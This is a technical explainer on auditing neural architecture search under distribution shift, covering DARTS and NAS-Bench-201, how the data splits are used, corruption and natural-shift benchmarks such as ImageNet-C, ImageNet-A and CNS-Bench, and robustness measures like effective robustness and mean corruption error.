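# Auditing neural architecture search under distribution shift

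## How architecture search works and where the data can shift

Neural architecture search, or NAS, is the automated design of neural networks. An algorithm measures or estimates how well each of many candidate architectures performs on a dataset and returns the one that scores best. An architecture is the set of operations that a network applies to its input and the connections between them. The weights, which are the numbers inside those operations, come from training. When Elsken, Metzen and Hutter surveyed the field in *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), most architectures in use still came from human experts working by trial and error. They credit Zoph and Le's 2017 result, which took 800 graphics processors three to four weeks, with making automated search a mainstream research topic.

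An architecture search usually scores candidate networks on data similar to their training data. In use, a network may receive different data, such as images taken with a different camera, taken in fog, or heavily compressed. Distribution shift is any such difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives later. Auditing architecture search under distribution shift means testing whether the networks it selects stay accurate when the data change. Nearly all the published evidence concerns image classification, where a network assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes, and much of it dates from 2021 to 2024.

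### The search space

Elsken and colleagues divide a search into three parts. The search space is the set of architectures the search can choose from. The search strategy determines which candidates to try, and performance estimation scores each one.

A search strategy can only return architectures in its search space, so the people who define the space do part of the design. Most search spaces use cells, which are small networks that a fixed outer structure repeats many times. The search designs only the cell, which makes the problem smaller and lets researchers reuse a cell on another dataset by changing the number of copies.

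Dong and Yang (2020), in *NAS-Bench-201*, built a cell space small enough to train in full. Their cell has four nodes, each holding a feature map (the grid of numbers that an image has become at that point in the network). An edge runs from every earlier node to every later one, which makes six edges. Each edge carries one of five operations:

- a 1×1 convolution, a learned filter that combines the values at a single position;
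- a 3×3 convolution, which also takes in the neighboring positions;
- 3×3 average pooling, which replaces each value with the mean of its neighborhood;
- a skip connection, which passes the map on unchanged;
- "zeroize", which removes the edge.

A node adds up whatever arrives on its incoming edges. Six edges with five options each give 5^6 = 15,625 cells.

Many of these cells are the same network under different labels. For example, one cell might send its input by a skip connection to node 2 and then through a 3×3 convolution to node 4, with every other edge removed. Another might send the input straight to node 4 through a 3×3 convolution, and both would compute the same thing. Dong and Yang count 12,751 distinct cells after merging duplicates due to skip connections, and 6,466 after also merging those due to removed edges. The outer structure holds fifteen copies of the chosen cell, in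 three stages of five, so changing one edge in the cell changes the finished network in fifteen places.

### Random, evolutionary and differentiable search

Random search draws and scores architectures at random until the budget runs out, then keeps the best. Evolutionary search starts from a population of scored architectures. At each step, it samples some of them, takes a good one as the parent, makes a small change such as a different operation on one edge, scores the offspring and adds it to the population. Regularized evolution, the variant that Dong and Yang tested, also discards the oldest member at each step, which makes the search less greedy than discarding the worst.

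Random search and evolution each had a budget of 12,000 seconds of simulated training time on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small color images in ten classes, and each search was repeated 500 times. The architectures that random search selected averaged 93.70% test accuracy, and those that evolution selected averaged 93.92%. The best architecture in the space reaches 94.37%, and ResNet, a well-known hand-designed network, reaches 93.97%. All these figures are clean accuracy, which is accuracy on test data from the same distribution as the training data. The selected networks differ so little in clean accuracy that any large difference between them would have to appear on another measure.

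Differentiable search drops the trial of separate candidates. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, put all the candidate operations on every edge at once and let gradient descent, the method that trains ordinary network weights in small error-reducing steps, decide how much each should count. The edge from node *i* to node *j* computes a mixture:

$$m(x)=p_1\,o_1(x)+\dots+p_K\,o_K(x),\qquad p_k=\frac{e^{\alpha_k}}{e^{\alpha_1}+\dots+e^{\alpha_K}}$$

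Here $x$ is the feature map at node $i$, $o_1$ to $o_K$ are the candidate operations, $p_k$ is the share of $o_k$ in the mixture, and $\alpha_k$ is a trainable number for that operation on that edge. The fraction is a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. For example, three operations with $\alpha$ values of 2, 1 and 0 would get shares of about 67%, 24% and 9%. All $\alpha$ values start at zero, so every operation begins with an equal share.

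The search then has two sets of numbers to fit, the architecture parameters α and the network weights $w$, and it fits them to different data:

$$\min_{\alpha}\;L_{val}(w^*(\alpha),\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^*(\alpha)=\arg\min_{w}L_{train}(w,\alpha)$$

The loss $L$ measures how wrong the network's predictions are. For any α, the best weights minimize the loss on the training data, and the best α is the one whose best weights give the lowest loss on the validation data. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (Shukla, Sinha and Hamid, 2026) explains such two-level problems through a leader who moves first and a follower who responds as well as possible. In architecture search, α is the leader's choice and the weights are the follower's response.

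Solving the lower problem exactly would mean training the network to completion after every small change in α. DARTS instead alternates between one step on α with validation data and one step on $w$ with training data. In the more accurate version, the step on α approximates $w^*(\alpha)$ with the weights moved one training step ahead.

Keeping the two datasets separate matters a good deal. When Liu and colleagues pooled them and alternately fitted α and $w$ on all the data, the resulting cell had a test error of 4.16% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.76% for the two-level version and 3.29% for random search. They suspect that α had overfitted, meaning it had adapted to peculiarities of the training images that don't recur in new ones.

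At the end of the search, DARTS converts the mixture into an ordinary network. For each intermediate node, it keeps the two strongest operations that come from different earlier nodes, excluding "zeroize", and deletes the rest. It also discards the weights from the search. Liu and colleagues searched with a network of 8 cells for 50 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), then built a network of 20 cells from the result and trained it from scratch for 600 epochs. The network they tested was therefore quite different from the one the search had optimized.

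That gap can lead the search to a poor architecture. In the NAS-Bench-201 space, Dong and Yang found a correlation of only 0.08 to 0.09 between the preferences encoded in DARTS's α values and the true accuracy of the architectures. DARTS ended up selecting a cell made entirely of skip connections, which reaches 54.30% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They caution that the DARTS settings came from a different search space. Shukla and colleagues compared published results and concluded that methods built on the two-level formulation generally beat those that sample architectures. Dong and Yang's experiment showed the opposite, so it seems safer to treat the ranking of strategies as specific to a search space and its settings.

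### How candidates get their scores

The most reliable way to score a candidate is to train it fully and measure its validation accuracy, but this is too slow for most searches. Shorter training saves time, but the reliability of the score depends on the training schedule. In NAS-Bench-201, validation accuracy after a complete 12-epoch schedule correlates at 0.91 with validation accuracy after full training. Stopping a 200-epoch schedule at epoch 12 lowers the correlation to 0.75, because the learning rate has not yet shrunk.

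A supernet is a single large network that contains every architecture in the search space. Architectures with an operation in common share that operation's weights, so one training run covers all the candidates. DARTS's mixture is a supernet, which *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) also calls the weight-sharing or one-shot model. To score one candidate, a researcher can switch off the rest of the supernet and evaluate the remaining network on validation data.

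The shared weights are a compromise, so they may not rank candidates correctly. Dong and Yang compared supernet scores with true accuracies for several training methods. The correlation ranged from close to zero for DARTS to 0.90 for a method that trains uniformly sampled candidates. The 0.90 fell to 0.09 when the normalization layers, which rescale the feature maps, used averages stored during training instead of statistics from the current batch of images.

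*LESS* (2026) separates encountering strong architectures from reliably selecting them with shared weights. It also describes zero-cost proxies, an alternative that scores untrained networks from their activations or gradients, and notes that the resulting rankings vary between search spaces and datasets. Telling a bad search strategy from a bad score is harder with supernets than with other methods because one-shot methods inherently couple the two, as the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) points out.

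Researchers studying search methods can also use a table of precomputed results. Dong and Yang trained all 15,625 architectures and published their accuracies on three datasets, epoch by epoch. A strategy that scores candidates separately can look up each result, which cuts the search time from hours to a fraction of a second. Supernet methods still have to train their supernet, but they can look up the accuracy of the architecture they select. Dong and Yang also released the trained weights, which are useful for auditing. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) used them in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* to test all 6,466 distinct networks on altered images without training any.

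### Where the data enter

Data come into a search at four stages. The last column gives the split that Dong and Yang use for CIFAR-10.

| Stage | What the data determine | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Search training | Weights of the candidates or the supernet | 25,000 |
| Search validation | Ranking of the candidates | 25,000 others |
| Final training | Weights of the selected architecture | Both halves, 50,000 |
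| Testing | Reported accuracy | 10,000 held out |

Validation data may be used for more than one purpose. Liu and colleagues ran DARTS four times, trained each resulting cell for 100 epochs, and picked the one with the highest validation accuracy. They did not use the test images for the search or the selection.

Researchers routinely search for an architecture on one dataset and train it on another. Liu and colleagues took the cell from their CIFAR-10 search and trained it on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, where its error of 26.7% was within the range of other searched architectures (24.3% to 27.5%). Such transfer is not guaranteed. In NAS-Bench-201, architecture rankings on different datasets broadly agree over the whole space, but the correlation drops steeply among the best architectures, which are the ones a search has to choose between.

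The following notation distinguishes two questions that an audit can address. Let $A(S)$ be the architecture that a search selects from search data $S$, and let $\mathrm{acc}(a;T,E)$ be the accuracy of architecture $a$ when trained on $T$ and tested on $E$.

*Does the selected network stay accurate on shifted test data?* Shifted data $E'$ replace the test set, while the search data and the final training data stay the same. The auditor measures $\mathrm{acc}(A(S);T,E')$ and compares it with the same accuracy for other architectures.

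To test whether shifted search data lead to a worse choice of architecture, an auditor replaces the search data $S$ with altered data $S'$ and keeps the final training data $T$ and test data $E$ clean. The damage is the loss of accuracy, $\mathrm{acc}(A(S);T,E)-\mathrm{acc}(A(S');T,E)$. Coalson, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this design in *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off*. They ran DARTS on altered images and retrained the resulting architecture on clean ones. If they had used the altered images for retraining as well, a loss of accuracy could have come from either bad weights or a bad architecture.

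The answers can differ. A search might select the same architecture whatever happens to its data, and that architecture might still fail in fog.

### Why a random validation split hides the problem

Most searches create their validation set by randomly splitting the available training data. Both parts then follow the same distribution, so validation accuracy estimates how well a candidate architecture will do on more data of that kind. If two architectures both score 94% on validation images but would score 70% and 50% on noisy images, the search would rate them equally on accuracy. A larger validation set from the same data would make both estimates more precise, but it still wouldn't show the difference on noisy images.

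Like the validation set, a held-out test set from the same source cannot reveal sensitivity to shift, because that requires images of a different kind. But a search that compares thousands of candidates on the same validation images may pick one that scored well partly by luck, and the test set can expose this because its images are fresh.

Bai, Ye and colleagues (2021) make this criticism of conventional searches in *NAS-OoD* and propose generating shifted images for the validation step. Evidence that models with similar accuracy on familiar data can behave differently on shifted data comes from outside architecture search. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a way to train several such models. It concludes that without further assumptions, validation on familiar data is not a reliable way to select models for shifted data, but acknowledges that other work suggests the opposite.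 The disagreement is partly empirical. If accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data rise together across the architectures in a search space, a random split will still steer the search toward decent choices. Establishing whether they do requires measuring both, not just validation scores.

### Shift and adversarial perturbation

Papers on architecture search use "robustness" for two different properties. One is accuracy under distribution shift. The other is resistance to adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image that an attacker computes in order to make a particular network fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, write the difference as an average against a minimum:

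$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P(f(c(x))=y)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}P(f(x+\delta)=y)$$

In the left expression, $f$ is the classifier, $y$ is the correct label, and $c$ is a corruption, such as blur or snow, drawn from a set $C$ without regard to the classifier. In the right expression, $\delta$ is the most damaging change to the image $x$ within a small budget $b$.

The simplest attack that Jung and colleagues ran shows how closely the perturbation depends on the network:

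$$\tilde{x}=x+\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The attacker computes which direction of change in each pixel would raise the network's loss $J$, then moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in that direction. The formula includes the weights $\theta$, so two architectures are tested on different attacked images, whereas a test on common corruptions uses the same images for both. Some attacks need no gradients, but they still search for a harmful change by checking the target network's outputs.

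A good result on either adversarial robustness or corruption robustness is weak evidence about the other. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that greater robustness to adversarial perturbations does not imply greater robustness to common corruptions. However, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one adversarial defense, which attackers had already bypassed, also made predictions considerably more stable under ordinary small changes such as shifts in brightness.

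Some architecture searches use images designed to target a supernet. Bai and colleagues train a generator to produce images that raise the supernet's loss, and Coalson and colleagues craft altered search images against a supernet. An audit of distribution shift can include either method, as long as the auditor chooses the final test images without reference to any candidate network.

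## Choosing the shifted test data and the measure

An audit needs test images that differ from the training images in the same ways as the images the network will process in use. For a roadside camera, fog, snow, blur and heavy compression will affect the images, while the roads and vehicles stay much the same. A network that sorts pictures from the web will receive drawings and sculptures of familiar objects. When a network that analyzes tissue slides moves to a new hospital, the stain, scanner and patients can all change at once.

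It helps to write down what will change, what will stay the same and how strong the change is likely to be, and then to look for data with the same pattern. The clean and shifted test data must also cover the same classes. Some sets of classes are easier to tell apart than others, so a difference in accuracy could otherwise come from the classes instead of the shift. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks under many kinds of shift. Where a shifted test set covered only some of the ImageNet classes, they measured clean accuracy on those classes alone. For natural shifts, they used only test sets whose labels people had thoroughly reviewed, since wrong labels would lower the score of even a perfect network.

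### Common corruptions

Common corruptions are synthetic image degradations at graded severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich made the standard set, ImageNet-C, by degrading the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set in 15 ways:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise;
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

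Each type comes in five severities, so the full set has 15 × 5 × 50,000 = 3.75 million test images. CIFAR-10-C applies the same scheme to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, for a total of 750,000. These sizes overstate the evidence somewhat, because every photograph appears 75 times.

The clean and corrupted versions show the same photograph, so a loss of accuracy must come from the corruption rather than from harder subjects. Many corruption types also have a physical cause that an auditor can look for in the intended setting. Gaussian noise appears in low light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and frost forms on cold lenses. The corruptions are not perfectly isolated, because Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with added noise also has slight compression damage.

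ImageNet-C applies filters to existing photographs, so it doesn't test shifts such as new viewpoints, unfamiliar scenes or different examples of an object. It also applies only one corruption at a time, whereas a photograph taken on a winter night may have noise, blur and snow together.

A companion set, ImageNet-P, tests whether predictions stay stable. It turns each validation image into a sequence of more than 30 frames that differ only slightly, for example by sliding the picture one pixel at a time. The measure is the flip probability:

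$$\mathrm{FP}(a)=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f_a(x_j^{(i)})\neq f_a(x_{j-1}^{(i)})\big]$$

Here $f_a$ is the trained network with architecture $a$, $m$ is the number of sequences and $n$ is the number of frames in each. The bold 1 equals one when the prediction changes between neighboring frames and zero otherwise. Noise frames have no natural order, so each prediction is compared with the one for the clean first frame instead. Flip probability is only useful alongside accuracy, because the formula doesn't use the correct labels and a network that gives the same wrong answer throughout gets a perfect score of zero.

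### Natural shifts

Natural shifts use unmodified images from a different source. The mildest well-known example is ImageNetV2, introduced in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). It has ten new photographs for each of the 1,000 classes, and its makers tried to match the original test set as closely as possible. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) says that matching the original difficulty meant selecting the images that crowd workers found easiest and most obvious.

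ImageNetV2 therefore tests whether accuracy holds on a fresh sample collected in much the same way. On its Threshold0.7 version, the eleven networks with the best original scores lost between 2.2 and 2.7 points, and none moved more than two places in the ranking. The top three scored 80.1% to 80.3%, with uncertainty of about 0.8 points either way, so a swap among them is not meaningful. An auditor would learn little from this test about accuracy on foggy images or drawings.

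ObjectNet differs more from ImageNet but shares 113 classes with it. People photographed the objects in a variety of scenes, which gives some control over factors such as the background, but Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) note in *ImageNet-D* that collecting the dataset took 5,982 workers.

ImageNet-R contains renditions of objects, such as paintings and sculptures, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2025) uses both to test vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The paper lists 30,000 images in 200 classes for ImageNet-R and 50,000 images in all 1,000 classes for ImageNet-Sketch. Both sets suit a network that must recognize objects without photographic color and texture. But they don't isolate style, because a sculpture or tattoo of a dog may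 also differ from a photograph in shape and viewing angle, and any of these changes could cause a failure.

Video provides a natural counterpart to ImageNet-P. Taori and colleagues used two sets of video frames in which nearby frames look alike to people, and scored each network on the frame it handled worst in a 20-frame neighborhood. Because that frame depends on the network, the score is closer to an adversarial test than to an average over a shift. The sets are also small, at 1,109 and 2,530 images.

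A good corruption score is weak evidence of robustness to natural shifts. Taori and colleagues measured how far networks with a robustness treatment or extra training data exceeded the accuracy predicted from their clean scores. The excess on corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with the excess on ImageNetV2. Results on some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, tracked the natural shifts better than the average over all corruptions did, but networks trained on those two corruptions gained little on the natural shifts. The networks date from 2020 or earlier, so the finding may not carry over unchanged to newer ones. It is still a good reason to include at least one natural test set when the expected shift is natural.

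### Generated images

Image generators can produce scenes that would be hard to photograph in large numbers. Zhang and colleagues built ImageNet-D with Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text prompts. They paired 113 classes with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, using prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field", and used the class in the prompt as the correct label. They kept only the images that all four of their chosen networks misclassified.

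Because a generator can draw the wrong thing, 679 crowd workers checked the images. They could also accept an image if the object could serve the function of the named class, so some labels are looser than ImageNet's.

ImageNet-D nominally changes one factor at a time, but 3,764 of its 4,835 images test backgrounds, so the overall score mostly measures sensitivity to unusual surroundings. An auditor who cares about texture or material should look at those subsets separately, though each contains only about 500 images.

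Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, made the strength of the shift adjustable. They trained a small set of extra weights for the generator for each combination of class and shift:

$$\theta^*=\theta+s\cdot\theta_{\mathrm{shift}}$$

The generator's original weights are $\theta$, the extra weights are $\theta_{\mathrm{shift}}$, and $s$ sets the strength of the extra weights. For example, raising $s$ adds more snow. The extra weights stay off during the first quarter of the generation steps, when the picture's layout takes shape, so the scene remains roughly the same as $s$ increases.

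CNS-Bench has 14 shifts. Eight are styles, such as cartoon, graffiti and tattoo, and six are conditions, such as heavy snow, fog and sandstorm. It covers 100 ImageNet classes with 192,168 images, divided equally among the unshifted setting and five shift strengths.

When the shift is strong, the object can disappear from the image, making the label wrong. Dünkel and colleagues compared each image with its prompt and with its unshifted version, using networks that had not trained on ImageNet, and removed images that failed two of four checks. On hand-labeled images, this removed 12% of the valid ones. A simpler filter that only checked how well the image matched the text removed 36%. Many of those were hard images, so removing them made the classifiers look more robust than they were. In a user study, about 1% of the images left in the benchmark no longer showed the right class.

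Filtering cannot remove every weakness of generated images. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that biases in the generator's training data can cause unintended changes alongside the intended one, and that generated images generally differ from real ones. They also compared their weather images with OOD-CV, a set of real photographs labeled by individual conditions such as weather. A ResNet-50 kept about 95% accuracy on the generated images up to a strength of 1.5 and then declined, but it still did better than on the real photographs. They attribute the difference to other changes in the real set, such as image quality and size. A simpler explanation would also fit the result, namely that the generated weather is milder than real weather.

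### Data split by domain or context

Another approach is to use data that already come from several sources and hold one source out for testing. Each source, such as a hospital, a camera or an artistic style, is called a domain. PACS has seven classes of object in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers usually train on three styles and test on the fourth. NICO labels each photograph with an object and a context, so a researcher can train a model on dogs on grass and test it on dogs in snow. WILDS collects datasets from real applications, including tissue slides from different hospitals and wildlife photographs from different camera locations.

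These splits come closest to testing whether a network will work at a new site. They make a failure hard to explain, because the domains differ in several ways at once. Even the weather photographs in OOD-CV differ from its ordinary ones in more than weather. Testing on one held-out domain also gives only one example of a shift, so repeating the test with each domain held out in turn is better. The held-out domain must stay out of both the architecture search and the final training.

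Taori and colleagues cite a comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which ordinary training matched or beat eight methods designed for data from several domains. An audit on this kind of data should therefore include ordinary training as a reference.

The table gives a starting point for each kind of expected change.

| Expected change | Test data | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, blur, weather or compression in familiar scenes | ImageNet-C or CIFAR-10-C | 3.75 million or 750,000 |
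| New photographs from a similar source | ImageNetV2 | 10,000 |
| Artworks and drawings in place of photographs | ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch | 30,000 or 50,000 |
| Unusual background, texture or material | ImageNet-D | 4,835 |
| Style or weather of increasing strength | CNS-Bench | 192,168 |
| New site, style or context | A split of WILDS, PACS or NICO | Depends on the split |

### Test sets filtered against particular models

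ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded images that users of sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr had labeled, and ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each. They removed an image if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. To keep the mistakes varied, they kept at most 15 images for each confusion between two classes, and they picked the final images by hand. For dragonflies, the ResNet-50 filter reduced 81,413 images to 8,925, and later selection reduced these to 1,452 and then to 80. The final set has 7,500 images in 200 classes, and they estimate that people classify about 90% of them correctly.

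A test set built from images that particular networks misclassify can favor architectures unlike those networks. The two networks used to filter ImageNet-A fail on every image in it by construction, so a searched architecture beating a ResNet-50 there means very little. Other networks that make similar errors are also at a disadvantage.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how far this goes. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the images expose weaknesses that networks share, since a DenseNet-121, another hand-designed network, scored only about 2% even though it wasn't used in the filtering. Taori and colleagues found that the results changed sharply at the clean accuracy of a ResNet-50. Less accurate networks scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level each extra point of clean accuracy brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A. The images seem to be hard for networks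 of about that accuracy or lower, and much less so for better ones. Two architectures on either side of that level could therefore differ greatly on ImageNet-A even if their clean accuracy differed only slightly.

Filtering test data can change how models rank. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) filtered the same test data for language tasks with different models and found that the ranking of the tested models depended on which model did the filtering. The test could be unfairly hard for models built on the same pretrained model as the filter. On two datasets, strong filters also left all the models with accuracies between about 35% and 45%, so close together that a few examples could change a model's rank.

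ImageNet-D has the same problem in principle. Three of its four filtering networks are versions of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, and the fourth is a ResNet-50. Before filtering, one of those CLIP versions got about 94% to 96% of the generated images right, so the final set is a small and unusual part of what the generator produced. Yet other CLIP networks scored about 22% on the final set, compared with 8% to 13% for networks trained only on images with class labels. CLIP's broader training data may have outweighed the disadvantage of resembling the filter. Separating the two effects would require results for all the networks on the unfiltered images.

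*Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* (2023) accepts that the generator and the models guiding the selection bias a generated test set, but argues that this bias is preferable to the selection bias of fixed datasets. It recommends using several guiding models to reduce the bias. For comparing architectures, it seems safest to treat a filtered set as a supplement and check whether an unfiltered set gives the same ranking.

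### Augmentation that resembles the test

Most training recipes include augmentation, which makes random changes to the training images, such as crops, mirror images or shifts in color. If these changes resemble the test corruptions, a high score may reflect training on similar images. For example, a searched architecture trained with changes in brightness and contrast would have an advantage on two of the 15 ImageNet-C corruption types over a rival trained without them.

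Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the ImageNet-C corruptions and ask researchers to disclose it if they do. Their rules allow standard augmentation and other distortions, including uniform noise, which is fairly similar to the Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. Researchers can therefore follow these rules and still train on distortions that resemble those in the test.

The benefit of an overlap may be narrow. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for other types. Augmentation can also help well beyond the distortions it applies. Taori and colleagues found that combining two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, raised accuracy on ImageNet-R 11.2 points above what clean accuracy predicted, a gain that came from the training recipe rather than the architecture.

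For tests on less familiar distortions, Hendrycks and Dietterich provide four extra corruptions, one for each category:

- speckle noise, which tends to be stronger where the image is brighter;
- Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with an average that gives nearby pixels more weight;
- spatter, which imitates rain or mud on a lens;
- saturate, which makes the colors stronger or weaker.

In *BIRD*, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025) used the four extra corruption types as a held-out test. They trained one group of networks on the 15 standard corruptions, transferred the resulting robustness to a second group given only clean images, and tested the second group on the extra types at all five severities. However, their main score pools clean and corrupted images. An audit should report the two separately so that a gain in clean accuracy isn't mistaken for a gain under shift.

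Hendrycks and Dietterich offered the extra types for validation. Once a researcher has used them to choose an architecture or a training setting, they no longer work as a held-out test. They are also not entirely new, since Gaussian blur is close to defocus blur and saturate resembles the color changes in many augmentation recipes. Spatter probably has the least in common with ordinary training, so it makes sense to report the four scores separately.

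### What an average over corruptions can hide

Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 networks on CNS-Bench and found that their ranking could change with the type and strength of the shift. Under the painting style, a standard vision transformer lost less accuracy than the other architectures at low strength and more at high strength. Under the cartoon style, the ranking was the same at every strength. They counted networks as tied when their uncertainty ranges overlapped, so at least some of the changes are unlikely to be chance. Rankings also changed across seven levels of the ImageNet-C contrast corruption, so the effect isn't limited to generated images.

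In an invented example, network P scores 80% in light fog and 40% in heavy fog, while network Q scores 65% and 55%. Both average 60%. At a site where 90% of foggy images have light fog, P would score 76% and Q 64%. If the dangerous mistakes are those made in heavy fog, Q could still be the better choice for that site.

When the auditor knows roughly how often each condition occurs, a weighted average is better than a plain one:

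$$\mathrm{acc}_w(a)=\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{acc}_k(a),\qquad \sum_k w_k=1$$

The accuracy under condition $k$ is $\mathrm{acc}_k(a)$, and $w_k$ is that condition's share of the images in use. Hendrycks and Dietterich also define corruption robustness using real-world frequencies, but their benchmark weights all 15 corruption types equally because no single set of frequencies would fit every use.

Ho and colleagues found that the accuracies of 1,000 vision transformers from one search space spread further apart as the corruptions became more severe. An average that weights all severities equally can therefore still give the severe levels more influence on the ranking.

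If the strength of a shift can be adjusted, an auditor can also record each image's failure point, the lowest strength at which a network misclassifies it. Dünkel and colleagues found that failures accumulated gradually with snow but clustered around a strength of 1.5 with the cartoon style. They suggest that the networks may have begun classifying the images as "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. Average accuracy would have shown the drop but given no clue to its cause.

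### Shifted accuracy, the gap and effective robustness

Write $\mathrm{acc}_{clean}(a)$ for the accuracy of architecture $a$ on clean test images and $\mathrm{acc}_{shift}(a)$ for its accuracy on shifted ones, after the same training. For $n$ shifted images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, shifted accuracy and the accuracy gap are:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{shift}(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f_a(x_i)=y_i],\qquad \mathrm{gap}(a)=\mathrm{acc}_{clean}(a)-\mathrm{acc}_{shift}(a)$$

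A small gap is not necessarily good. A network that guesses at random among ten equally common classes scores about 10% on both tests and has almost no gap.

Effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues introduced, compares a network with others of the same clean accuracy:

$$\rho(a)=\mathrm{acc}_{shift}(a)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{clean}(a)\big)$$

The function $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy that a reference set of networks leads one to expect. Taori and colleagues fitted it to 78 networks that had trained on the standard ImageNet training set without any robustness treatment. They first rescaled both accuracies, as fractions between 0 and 1, and then drew a straight line with slope $u$ and intercept $v$:

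$$\mathrm{logit}\big(\beta(x)\big)=u\cdot\mathrm{logit}(x)+v,\qquad \mathrm{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so the line cannot predict an accuracy above 100%. The fit was very close for ImageNetV2 ($r^2$ = 1.00, where 1 is a perfect fit) and looser for one of the video sets (0.83).

The following numbers are invented, in percentage points:

| | Network A | Network B |
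|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80 | 76 |
| Shifted accuracy | 50 | 48 |
| Accuracy gap | 30 | 28 |
| Shifted accuracy on the reference line | 49 | 45 |
| Effective robustness | 1 | 3 |

Network A has the higher shifted accuracy, but Network B has the smaller gap and the higher effective robustness. Someone who needs the fewest mistakes on these shifted images should choose A. A researcher looking for design features that protect against the shift might learn more from B, because clean accuracy explains less of its shifted accuracy.

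Effective robustness can rise while accuracy on the shifted data falls. Taori and colleagues found that networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on one of the video sets. But ResNet-50 networks with this training had a shifted accuracy 8.5 points lower, on average, than the same network without it. Taori and colleagues call this difference in shifted accuracy relative robustness, and they recommend looking for an improvement in both effective and relative robustness.

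The meaning of effective robustness in an architecture audit depends on the reference set. If the reference networks are random architectures from the same search space, a positive value means that the searched architecture does better under shift than others in the space with equal clean accuracy. If they are hand-designed networks, it means that the architecture does better under shift than expected from those designs. In both cases, the reference networks need the same training recipe as the searched architecture, or the result will include the effect of the recipe. Their range of clean accuracy should also include that of the searched architecture, because the fitted line is unreliable outside the range of the data. Taori and colleagues caution that under other shifts the expected accuracy may depend on more than clean accuracy, including the architecture itself.

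### Corruption error

Results on ImageNet-C often come as a mean corruption error, or mCE, which uses error rates in place of accuracies. For corruption $c$ at severity $s$, let $E_{s,c}(a)$ be the share of images that the network gets wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of AlexNet, an early image network, because some corruptions are harder than others:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c(a)=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}(a)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}(\mathrm{AlexNet})},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}(a)=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c(a)$$

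The relative form subtracts the clean error first and so measures how much the errors increase:

$$\mathrm{rCE}_c(a)=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}(a)-E_{clean}(a)\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}(\mathrm{AlexNet})-E_{clean}(\mathrm{AlexNet})\big)}$$

The relative mCE is the average of $\mathrm{rCE}_c$ over the 15 types. Lower is better for both measures, and AlexNet scores 100% on each. A ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%. It makes fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its error rate rises slightly more from clean to corrupted images than AlexNet's does.

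The two forms can rank networks differently, much as shifted accuracy and the gap do for networks A and B. On CNS-Bench, which uses the same formulas with its own shifts, ConvNeXt had a lower corruption error than DeiT3, a transformer of similar size (0.36 compared with 0.40), but a higher relative error (0.69 compared with 0.61).

Dividing by AlexNet's errors also gives more weight to corruptions on which AlexNet makes fewer errors. Suppose AlexNet gets 40% of images wrong under one corruption and 80% under another. Reducing a network's error by one percentage point lowers its corruption error by 2.5 points for the first and 1.25 for the second. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports the mCE alongside the plain average error, which avoids this weighting and is easier to interpret. It also notes that researchers have used slightly different ImageNet-C pipelines, so recomputing the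 scores of rival architectures is safer than copying them from other papers.

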